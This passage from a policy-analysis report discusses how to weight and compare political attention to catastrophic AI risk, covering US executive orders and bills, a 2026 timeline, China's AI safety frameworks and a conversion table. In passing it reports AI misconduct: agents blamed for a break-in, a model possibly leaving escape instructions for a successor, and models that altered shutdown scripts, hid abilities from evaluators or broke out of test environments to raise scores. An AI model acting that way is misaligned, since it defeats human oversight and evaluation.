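The three scoring methods deal with laws or bills, but much of American AI policy takes other forms. An executive order can take effect the day the president signs it, and a later president can cancel it just as quickly. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required reports on advanced models, lasted about 15 months. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that extended export controls to some AI model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and it had dropped the rule by May. A count of 2025 regulations that includes this rule does not show that it lasted only four months.

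One way to compare these instruments is to multiply three guesses:

weight = effect per year if everyone complies × share of companies that comply × expected years in force

If the effect per year is 1 in all three cases, a law with 90 percent compliance that lasts ten years gets a weight of 9. An order with the same compliance that lasts 15 months gets 1.1, and a voluntary promise that 40 percent of companies keep for three years gets 1.2.

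The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary promise. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments come at least a year before the Illinois audits and cover the main American developers, but companies can abandon them without breaking the law. The accord's weight should rise if the auditors start work on time, and if Congress or the states write the commitments into law.

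The accord's name also makes keyword searches less reliable. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. A search of federal documents for that phrase will now return texts about ordinary software, so an estimator who treats the phrase as a sign of catastrophic risk will overestimate the risk share.

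A speech has consequences mostly through the actions it leads to. The British government's promise in July 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models deserved a weight at the time equal to the chance of a law multiplied by the law's likely effect. If a bill had followed, the estimator would have had to count the speech and the bill as one event, or credit the speech only with making the bill more likely, to avoid double counting.

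### Weights before and after the outcome

All these weights depend on when the estimator assigns them. Before the outcome is known, she can use an expected value:

expected-value weight = chance of passage × effect if it passes + chance of failure × effect if it fails

A failed bill usually has almost no effect, but the effect can be positive if the bill leads to a better one, or negative if its defeat discourages other legislators. A weight assigned after the fact is based on what the measure did.

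Suppose legislators introduce 100 similar bills, each with a 3.5 percent chance of passing and an effect of 10 if it does. Weighted by expected value, the bills total 35. Weighted after the fact, they might total anywhere from 0 to about 70, because by luck anywhere from none to about seven might pass. The legislators would have done the same work whatever the total.

Weighting laws by how people judged them at the time, rather than by later judgements, can reverse a conclusion. Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, reexamined Mayhew's lists and found that divided government cut the number of laws seen as landmarks at the time by about 30 percent, while laws that only later writers called landmarks became more common. They preferred the judgements from the time for studying the politics of how much Congress gets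 done.

Weighting bills and laws by their expected consequences works better for estimating neglectedness, which concerns how much effort is going into a problem now, because luck doesn't change that effort. Weights assigned after the fact are suited to estimating solvability, which depends on which rules already exist. An estimator who gave the Colorado act a high weight in 2024 may have been right about how much attention it reflected that year, but by 2026 she should have lowered her estimate of how much protection it provides.

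Expected values are also easier to bias, because advocates tend to overrate their own bills' chances. Estimators can guard against this by starting from the average success rate, such as 12 percent for state AI bills in 2025, and adjusting it for the stage a bill has reached. They can also record each weight with its date and check it later, although the Illinois audit law will have little effect to measure before 2028.

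## Elite and mass attention as different resources

A bill's consequence weight depends on its chance of passing, which depends on who pays attention to it. Elite attention comes from officials, legislators, their staff and the people who advise or lobby them. Mass attention comes from the general public and includes votes, activism and poll responses. An estimator who uses both hearing counts and poll results needs to know whether they measure the same resource.

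### What each kind can do

Only a few hundred people have to agree for a federal bill to become law. A contested bill normally needs 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature. That is 279 people, plus the staff who write the text and the officials who carry it out. The same small group sets budgets, demands documents and questions witnesses.

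Legislative drafting time is scarce. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House office that drafts bills for members has 61 attorneys and received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, 72 percent more than two years earlier. That is about 92 requests per attorney, so an AI bill has to compete with many others for drafting time before anyone votes on it.

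Voters can't draft a bill or question a witness, but they can make legislators fear losing their seats. They can also give legislators cover to vote against a powerful industry, by letting them point to constituents who wanted that vote. Neither effect is reliable. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on more gun sales. The following April, a bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

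Public pressure also fades unless a political party takes up the issue. Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) traces how Democratic and Republican leaders took opposing positions on civil rights in the 1960s, after which voters gradually divided along party lines. The parties kept the issue in front of voters at every election, but each then had a reason to oppose the other's proposals. AI hasn't reached that point, since about half of Americans trust neither party to handle it.

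### When policy follows public opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 substantial changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy then changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the opinion change was large and the issue salient. This is a moderate effect, since the two would move in the same direction about half the time by chance.

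Paul Burstein's 2003 review of later studies also found that salience strengthens the influence of opinion. He later argued that such studies overstate opinion's influence, because pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent. Most bills are obscure, and nobody knows what the public thinks of them.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips avoided part of this problem by comparing states. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), they estimated opinion in every state on 39 policies and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on salient issues.

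The best-known sceptical result comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 study of 1,779 proposed federal policy changes. After controlling for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class. This criticism weakens the finding about affluent people more than the finding about interest groups.

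Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) uses the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan to explain why salience should matter so much. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, even under governments of different parties, because few voters paid attention. Legislators and journalists relied on the managers' expertise, and businesses dominated the informal working groups where much of the bargaining took place. When an issue becomes salient, politicians have something to gain from opposing business, and lobbying skill counts for less.

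Much of the governance of catastrophic AI risk looks like quiet politics. The main questions are technical, such as which models need testing and what an auditor should check. In August 2026 the White House reportedly finished a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before release. Lau and colleagues write that the framework relies on classified benchmarks and that officials briefed the leading companies on it without publishing it. More than two dozen advocates on the left and right asked to see it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for a copy, according to LaCasse's (2026) *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

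### Who leads whom

Public opinion can match policy because the public followed political leaders, not because it led them. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that people mostly form opinions by accepting messages from political leaders that fit their existing loyalties. Voters who follow politics most closely tend to agree with leaders when the leaders agree with each other, and to split furthest when leaders split by party.

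In experiments published in 2017, David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with American state legislators who sent letters to constituents. The letters were randomly assigned to state the legislator's position on an issue or leave it out. In a seemingly unrelated telephone survey, voters who had received the position often adopted it, even when the letter gave little justification. Voters also didn't think worse of legislators who took positions the voters had previously opposed. The letters came from politicians voters already knew as their representatives, so a stranger from a campaign group might have less effect.

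Legislators act on what they believe voters want. Representative Bill Foster, who is pushing for a House select committee on AI, told Politico that AI is consistently one of the top issues, "if not the top issue", when he talks to voters at home. National polls rank it far lower. The people who talk to him about AI may be unusual, or his own interest in it may affect what they bring up. Either way, his impression of mass attention is producing elite attention that polls would not predict.

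### From the Hugging Face breach to the White House Accord

The events of 2026 form an unusually clear sequence in which to look for both elite and mass attention. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates for July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier AI and national security |
| 1 July | The *Financial Times* reports advanced talks between the White House and AI companies on voluntary standards |
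| 16 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, discloses a break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents did it; Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing and incident reporting |
| 23 July | Two representatives, one from each party, introduce a bill requiring a way to shut down powerful systems |
| 10 August | House Democrats ask the Speaker for hearings with AI chief executives |
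| 9–10 September | OpenAI lobbies Congress for a national safety law; three senators are reported to be negotiating one |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 3 November | Voters who rank AI well below the cost of living elect a new Congress |
| 4 December | Three broad frontier AI bills are before Congress; companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors |

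Officials and legislators did nearly all of the early work. Warner's bill appeared on the day OpenAI took responsibility, five days after the break-in became public, so his staff had probably drafted much of it beforehand. Members of both parties were already worried before the breach. According to Rep. Min's office, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked at a House roundtable in April whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

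Congress had more trouble getting executives to testify. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August asking for open hearings, with chief executives under oath. All 19 signatories were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House. They cited the hacking incidents and the danger of a larger catastrophe, but also the threat to millions of jobs, so the letter's risk share is well below 100 percent. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Johnson could make the hearings happen. House Democrats also sent OpenAI written questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

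Pressure then came from both parties. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (Associated Press, 2026) reported separate demands for information on 10 September, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent the company 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation. Three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill that people close to the talks called the only realistic chance of legislation before the election, but by late September that chance looked slim.

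The White House moved faster because it needed no votes in Congress. It secured its voluntary commitments ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. But it had been negotiating voluntary standards before the breach, so the breach can't be the only cause.

### What voters did

Voters acted most directly on data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Mass attention normally needs legislators to act on it, but voters decide ballot measures themselves. Little of this counts as attention to catastrophic risk.

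The election also gave Democrats control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped to shape key races. Democratic control could have a large effect on AI oversight, because House Democrats had been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and a Democratic Speaker can schedule the hearings that Johnson didn't. Yet most voters were thinking about prices. Voters can therefore change who controls the agenda on AI without intending to, and a poll on AI's importance would not detect this.

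Public opinion may also have widened the range of acceptable bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three frontier bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A year earlier, the fight in Washington had been over whether to ban state AI rules altogether.

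### Why one case can't settle the question

Several causes overlapped between July and December. For example, according to the people who described the senators' negotiations, the main cause of the talks was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. An estimator who attributed that bill to the breach would be wrong about what brought the senators together.

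The share of Americans who chose AI as a priority rose from August to October, after Congress had started to act. Elite attention may have caused the rise, as Zaller would expect, or people may have reacted to the same news as their representatives. Campaign advertising and local fights over data centres could also explain it. Monthly polls are too infrequent to separate these causes, and we cannot observe how opinion would have changed in 2026 without a breach.

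The outcomes are also uncertain. The December bills are proposals, and the companies' promises to hire auditors were still untested on 4 December. Some apparent responses to the July breach were about something else. Members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at several hearings in early December, but CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) shows that at one of them he was answering claims that he had shared confidential information with an executive at another company, Megaspeed. Counting that hearing as a response to the breach would inflate the total.

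The case shows that officials can act on AI while voters care more about other things, but not how much further they would have gone under stronger public pressure or whether the new commitments will last.

### Meetings and lobbying

Companies have far better access to officials than campaigners do. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 28 July that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to see Senator Warner that week. Altman met Senator Ted Cruz on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The 19 representatives who wanted him to testify under oath had only a letter to press their request.

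Europe has a similar imbalance. Google alone had 10 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, almost as many as all of civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory, which compiled those figures, also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on the EU's digital laws in 2025, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying is growing quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. Issue One's broader count, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), found that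 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million from January to March.

These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including antitrust and government contracts. Some of the money supports regulation. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements in September, although a company that asks for a law also hopes to influence its contents. An estimator therefore can't count all industry lobbying as either hostile or helpful attention.

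### Campaign money

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and dark money groups don't disclose their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The two figures overlap because donations fund the spending, so an estimate should use only one.

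The super PACs belong to two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In the June Democratic primary for a New York House seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted it.

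After that race, the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public hostility to data centres seems to have made the industry's support a liability in close races.

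Election records can exaggerate what money achieves. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. Super PACs may still influence Congress if legislators fear them, but White thinks that fear has weakened.

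### A small layer of officials or public demand

The first argument for concentrating on officials is that it takes less work. If between 100 and 1,000 people make most of the important decisions on AI, a few dozen advocates could meet all of them several times a year. Persuading the public is slow. Broockman and Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods, move attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials can also act before an issue is salient, and the letter experiments suggest that some voters will then adopt their positions.

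This strategy is weakest when a measure would cost companies a lot, because advocates then compete with better-funded lobbyists in the quiet settings where Culpepper found that business usually wins. Officials also change jobs. The director of the federal centre that tests AI models left in July after three months, and advocates lost any understanding they had built up with him.

Those who favour building public demand argue that only voters can outweigh that advantage. In 2026, opposition to data centres grew too large for money to reverse. But voters may demand something other than what specialists want. A moratorium on data centres might slow the training of dangerous models, or it might move training abroad and do nothing about existing models. If one party adopts the cause, the other may block measures it would once have accepted.

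Whether elite or mass attention helps more depends on the policy. Advocates can probably win technical rules that companies don't strongly oppose, such as a format for incident reports, by talking to officials. Licensing or a limit on development would require legislators to defy the industry in public, and few will do so without voters' support.

### Added, kept apart or multiplied

Adding elite and mass attention together gives misleading totals. Poll respondents and committee chairs do different jobs, so no number of respondents can replace a chair in Congress. If voters' letters led to a hearing, adding the two would also count the same attention twice.

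A simple product, elite attention times mass attention, goes too far the other way. It implies that nothing happens when the public isn't interested, whereas Warner had a bill ready in July. A better rule lets mass attention change the effect of elite attention, and treats support and opposition differently:

net attention = m × S − H ÷ m

S is elite attention that supports safety measures, H is elite attention that opposes them, and m is a multiplier that equals 1 when the public isn't paying attention and rises with public demand for the measures. Dividing H by m is based on Culpepper's finding that business influence shrinks as salience grows.

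Suppose supportive elite attention comes to 4 units and hostile elite attention to 6. With no public interest, the net figure is −2. If public demand raises the multiplier m to 1.5, support counts as 6 and opposition as 4, so the net figure is +2. It turns positive once m exceeds about 1.22. In this example, public attention has no value on its own, but it determines whether elite attention helps.

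Nobody has measured m for AI. Its value should depend on the policy. For example, anger about electricity bills might raise it for a data centre moratorium but leave it at 1 for model testing. Researchers could estimate m with Lax and Phillips's method, comparing similar AI bills in states where voters care about the subject to different degrees. Few state bills concern frontier models, so a first estimate would probably have to come from bills on subjects such as chatbots and deepfakes.

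Until someone makes that estimate, an analyst should record elite and mass attention separately. Elite attention can go into the count of resources, with each event marked as positive or negative. Mass attention belongs in solvability, as an index of how willing legislators are to act. Campaign donations are already in dollars, but the analyst should subtract them from the dollar value assigned to any hearing or bill they helped to produce, to avoid counting them twice.

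## Comparing democracies and one-party states

Congress holds its hearings in public, and American pollsters can ask voters about any topic. Looking for the same signals of political attention in China gives strange results. According to the AI Index 2026 chart of G20 countries, China passed one AI law between 2016 and 2025, the same number as Argentina, Canada and India, while the United States passed 25. Yet Stanford HAI also counts 849 AI models released in China by 2025, more than in any country except the United States.

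The chart counts only enacted legislation, and China's AI rules come mostly from ministries, standards bodies and party documents. For example, the national standards committee TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every year since. Digital Policy Alert, the tracker that supplies the chart's data, has an entry for the second edition, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*, but files it under the executive branch, so documents like it don't add to China's total.

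### Signals that carry weight in China

The Chinese Communist Party sets priorities, which ministries and the legislature carry out. Attention to a new issue therefore tends to appear in party documents and regulators' drafts long before it appears in a law.

| Signal | What it is | Main difficulty in measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session | The party's two dozen or so top leaders hear a lecture on one subject | Outsiders see only a summary |
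| Central Committee decision | A policy document that about 200 senior party members approve at a full meeting | A single phrase can matter more than a long passage |
| Five-year plan | The state's economic and social programme, currently for 2026–30 | It comes too rarely to show yearly changes |
| Premier's annual report | A speech to the National People's Congress each March | It covers every policy area, so AI gets little space |
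| Ministry measures | Rules from regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Several ministries may issue one rule together |
| National standards | Technical requirements from bodies such as TC260 | Enforcement varies |
| Official newspapers | Party and state outlets such as People's Daily | Outlets reprint each other's articles |

Politburo study sessions come closest to measuring the leaders' scarce time, because only a limited number are held each year and each has a single theme. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that President Xi Jinping warned about loss of control at a session on future technologies in January 2026. She adds that "controllable", a common word in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A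 keyword search would count all of these together with the fear that people could lose control of advanced AI. The Chinese word *anquan* is similarly ambiguous because it means both "safety" and "security".

Decisions and plans matter because lower-level officials use them to justify their own work. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision on reform, for example, called for a system to oversee AI safety. The premier's report that year launched the AI Plus initiative to promote AI use throughout the economy. An estimator could measure the share of statements on a topic in each year's report, as researchers do with the State of the Union address.

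Newspaper counts need the most care. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article on AI and cybersecurity by Zou Zugeng, a professor. The article first appeared in Guangming Daily, the party's newspaper for academics and other intellectuals, and was reprinted by other outlets, including Qiushi, the party's theory journal. A database would count the original and its reprints as several articles, although they all make the same argument. The Qiushi reprint is still informative because it suggests that party editors approved of the argument, whereas an American editor may print an opinion piece she disagrees with.

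### Official statements on severe risk

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the first explicit official scenario of this risk to the 2024 framework, which said that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control.

The September 2025 edition went further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the new edition warned of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and said humans should make the final decision at critical stages. China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted a researcher at the Shanghai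 Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed on loss of control. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to control it. The framework describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments and into real systems to raise their scores. It also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance and published it on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week.

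None of the three editions of the framework is binding. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the law professor Wen Yuheng compared the latest edition to a measuring ruler that regulators can hold companies against. The CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The Straits Times reports that these require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" among the risks. The guidelines are stronger evidence of attention than the frameworks because they set requirements for companies, although the consequences of ignoring them are less clear.

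### How much is about content, growth or security

Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Most of these rules are not aimed at preventing catastrophe, so an estimator who counted every Chinese rule on AI "safety" as attention to catastrophe would include many censorship rules.

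Growth also comes ahead of safety. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority", and *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which China offered to other governments, opens by describing AI as a driver of industrial change.

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 gives a rough idea of the proportions. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), makes four recommendations in 19 sentences. Only one sentence (5 percent) says that AI must stay "always under human control", and four (21 percent) concern AI risk of any kind. The remaining sentence of the safety passage criticises countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a complaint about American policy. The other recommendations cover economic development, cultural diversity and international cooperation.

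Framework 3.0 gives a similar range. In its 48-page Chinese text, the section that covers loss of human control is about two pages long, or 4 percent of the total, and it also covers effects on society, culture and the environment. Adding the nine-page appendix on AI agents raises the share to 23 percent, but the framework's list of agent risks includes ordinary security problems such as stolen credentials.

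Security concerns can also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. The Straits Times reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September about the danger advanced American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. The framework lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk. Global Times, another state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, although Anthropic was worried about the same loss of control that Xi had mentioned two months earlier.

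Specialists disagree about how much the recent statements mean. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift, because leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks. She also notes that China still places only modest requirements on developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on. Arcesati doubts that leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI systems with goals of their own, and thinks the party may be more concerned with preserving human judgement and power in general. If she is right, the risk share for Xi's sentence on human control is below 5 percent.

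### Attention under authoritarian rule

Political scientists have tested whether governments without free elections allocate attention differently. In theory they could adjust policy more smoothly, since no opposition can block a change. Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, found the opposite. They studied the budgets of 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012, using spending as evidence of priorities. For each policy area they calculated

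change = (share of budget this year − share last year) ÷ share last year × 100

If a province raises education from 10 to 12 percent of its budget, the change is 20 percent. The researchers measured how all these changes were distributed with L-kurtosis, a number between 0 and 1. Steady adjustment that follows a bell curve gives about 0.12. A higher figure is a sign of punctuated equilibrium, with many tiny changes and a few very large ones.

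| Government | L-kurtosis of budget changes |
|---|---|
| Local governments in Denmark | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 0.37 |
| American states | 0.40 |
| Hong Kong, 1985–2007 | 0.49 |
| United States, national | 0.54 |
| Hong Kong, 1946–85 | 0.71 |
| Chinese provinces and regions, average | 0.87 |

Even Guangdong, one of the steadiest Chinese provinces at 0.66, had sharper budget changes than the United States. Hong Kong's budgets became steadier after political reforms in the 1980s. Baumgartner and colleagues' 2017 study of Brazil, Malta, Russia and Turkey also found sharper budget changes under authoritarian rule than under democracy.

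Chan and Zhao attribute the jumps to poor information. Local officials have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, the state limits the press, and opposition groups can't force new problems onto the agenda. Leaders may overlook a problem until it threatens the regime, then change policy drastically. To test this, they compared regions' budgets with labour disputes per person, a warning sign that officials take seriously. Regions with more disputes tended to have smoother budgets, though the correlation was modest (a Kendall's tau of −0.276). In about 64 percent of pairs of regions, the one with more disputes had less extreme jumps.

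The finding has weaknesses. The disputes data cover only 2002 to 2009, and if a province redefines a budget category, the change looks like a jump in priorities. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory in China* (2022), a review of 88 articles in Chinese, found the same pattern of long stability and sudden change, but only limited evidence that the jumps were larger than in democracies. Most of the articles were qualitative, so they were poorly suited to measuring the size of jumps.

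Low political attention in China one year is a poor basis for estimating attention the next. If leaders came to see loss of control over AI as a threat to the party, they could impose strict rules within months. Until then, attention may stay low even if the danger grows. Officials are also likely to notice catastrophic AI risk late, because it hasn't yet produced the disputes and complaints they monitor. The specialists who help draft the frameworks may partly make up for this.

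### Censorship and the missing polls

American estimates of mass attention depend on polls that let people name any issue. Nobody can run an equivalent poll in China and trust the answers, because naming the country's most important problem may amount to criticising the party. International companies ask Chinese respondents how they feel about AI, but those questions measure concern or support rather than salience.

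Social media is not a reliable substitute for other measures of public attention in a one-party state. *Scaling Authoritarian Information Control* used six years of data to test when the state tightens control over citizens' complaints. The level of control changed with political ceremonies, policy shifts and changes of leadership, but not with mass protests or major disasters. A drop in posts about AI could therefore reflect tighter control before a party meeting, and an estimate of the half-life of public interest based on such data might measure the timing of censorship instead.

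China's nearest equivalent to constituents' letters is the appeals system, through which people send complaints to government offices. These offices handled more than 10 million cases a year in the 2000s, according to research that Chan and Zhao cite. But officials often make complaining difficult or risky, and no comprehensive regional data exist. An estimator should record China's mass attention to catastrophic AI risk as unknown, since entering zero would imply that people don't care.

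### Parliaments, presidents and the EU

Democracies also differ from each other. In the United States, congressional committees both hold hearings and write laws, and neither the president nor any party leader can guarantee that a bill will pass. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government usually has a majority and controls most of the timetable, so most of its bills pass, while few from ordinary members do. If 90 percent of British government bills pass, compared with 3.5 percent of bills in Congress, a British government bill should count about 26 times as much as an American bill with the same effect. British hearings should count less than American ones, because the select committees that question ministers don't usually write laws.

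In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and national governments amend them, often settling the final text in closed meetings. Counting the Parliament's hearings would miss much of this work. The AI Index chart also has no bar for the EU, although the EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries.

Some democratic laws resemble Chinese plans more than American statutes. Stanford HAI says Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use, requires a national AI plan and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister. In a count of laws, it has the same weight as the much stricter TAKE IT DOWN Act.

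### Functional equivalents

It is fairer to compare signals by what they do. The two functions that matter most for neglectedness are using up officials' limited time and making companies change their behaviour.

| Function | United States | Parliamentary system | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes top leaders' time | Presidential address or summit | Cabinet decision or prime minister's speech | Meeting of national leaders | Politburo study session |
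| Takes specialist officials' time | Committee hearing, agency drafting | Select committee inquiry, ministry drafting | Commission drafting, Parliament committee | Ministry or TC260 drafting |
| Binds companies | Federal or state law, agency rule | Act of parliament, regulation | EU regulation | Ministry measure, standard that regulators enforce |

Framework 2.0 and California's SB 53 make a good test because TC260 published the framework on 15 September 2025 and California enacted SB 53 just two weeks later, on 29 September. Both deal with severe risks from advanced AI. Neither is included in the AI Index's count of national laws, although SB 53 appears in its separate count of state laws.

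The framework and the bill both took a lot of officials' time. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework's drafters came from government-linked technical bodies, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard on grading AI risks. In California, an expert report commissioned by the governor warned of "irreversible harms" in June 2025, and the legislature then debated and passed the bill. Nobody has published how many hours either took, so an estimator could reasonably value them equally on this function.

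On the second function, SB 53 is clearly stronger, because large developers have to obey it, while the framework only advises. But the framework's advice could become binding. An expected-value weight can allow for this. Suppose SB 53 has an effect of 1, and the framework's provisions on weapons and loss of control would have the same effect if regulators made them binding, or a tenth of it if they stayed advice. If p is the chance that they become binding,

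weight of the framework = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1

| Chance of becoming binding | Weight of the framework's severe-risk provisions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.55 |

The weight covers only those provisions, so she should give them a risk share of 100 percent and score the rest of the framework separately.

The evidence on p is mixed. China's standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect only about a year after its first framework, but labelling mostly serves content control. The May 2026 guidelines on agents made part of the advice on human control more specific. China has also had a national standard on the safety of generative AI since November 2025, but the introduction to its English translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while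 Chinese companies compete so fiercely. A p of about 20 percent seems reasonable, which would make the framework's severe-risk provisions worth a little over a quarter of SB 53.

The three editions of the framework should count as one continuing measure, as a reintroduced bill would. An estimator can add the official time spent on each new edition, but should raise the measure's weight only when a revision makes companies do more. By that test, the 2026 guidelines on agents probably deserve a larger increase than Framework 3.0.

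## Converting attention into dollars and working years

Consequence weights can show that a Chinese safety framework counts for about a quarter as much as a Californian law, but comparing either with staff and grants requires a conversion rate. The $400,000 value used so far for a hearing is illustrative. One widely used table already converts a form of attention into money, and its rates are a good starting point.

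### The rates in the 80,000 Hours table

80,000 Hours uses a table with columns for spending, staff and supporters to score how crowded a problem is. A higher score means a less crowded problem.

| Score | Annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
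| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

Amounts on the same row earn the same score, so anyone who uses the table is treating them as equal:

$100 million ÷ 1,000 staff = $100,000 per worker

$100 million ÷ 1 million supporters = $100 per supporter

One worker therefore counts as much as 1,000 supporters, and the rates are the same on every row. For amounts between rows, the score is 22 − 2 × log₁₀(dollars a year).

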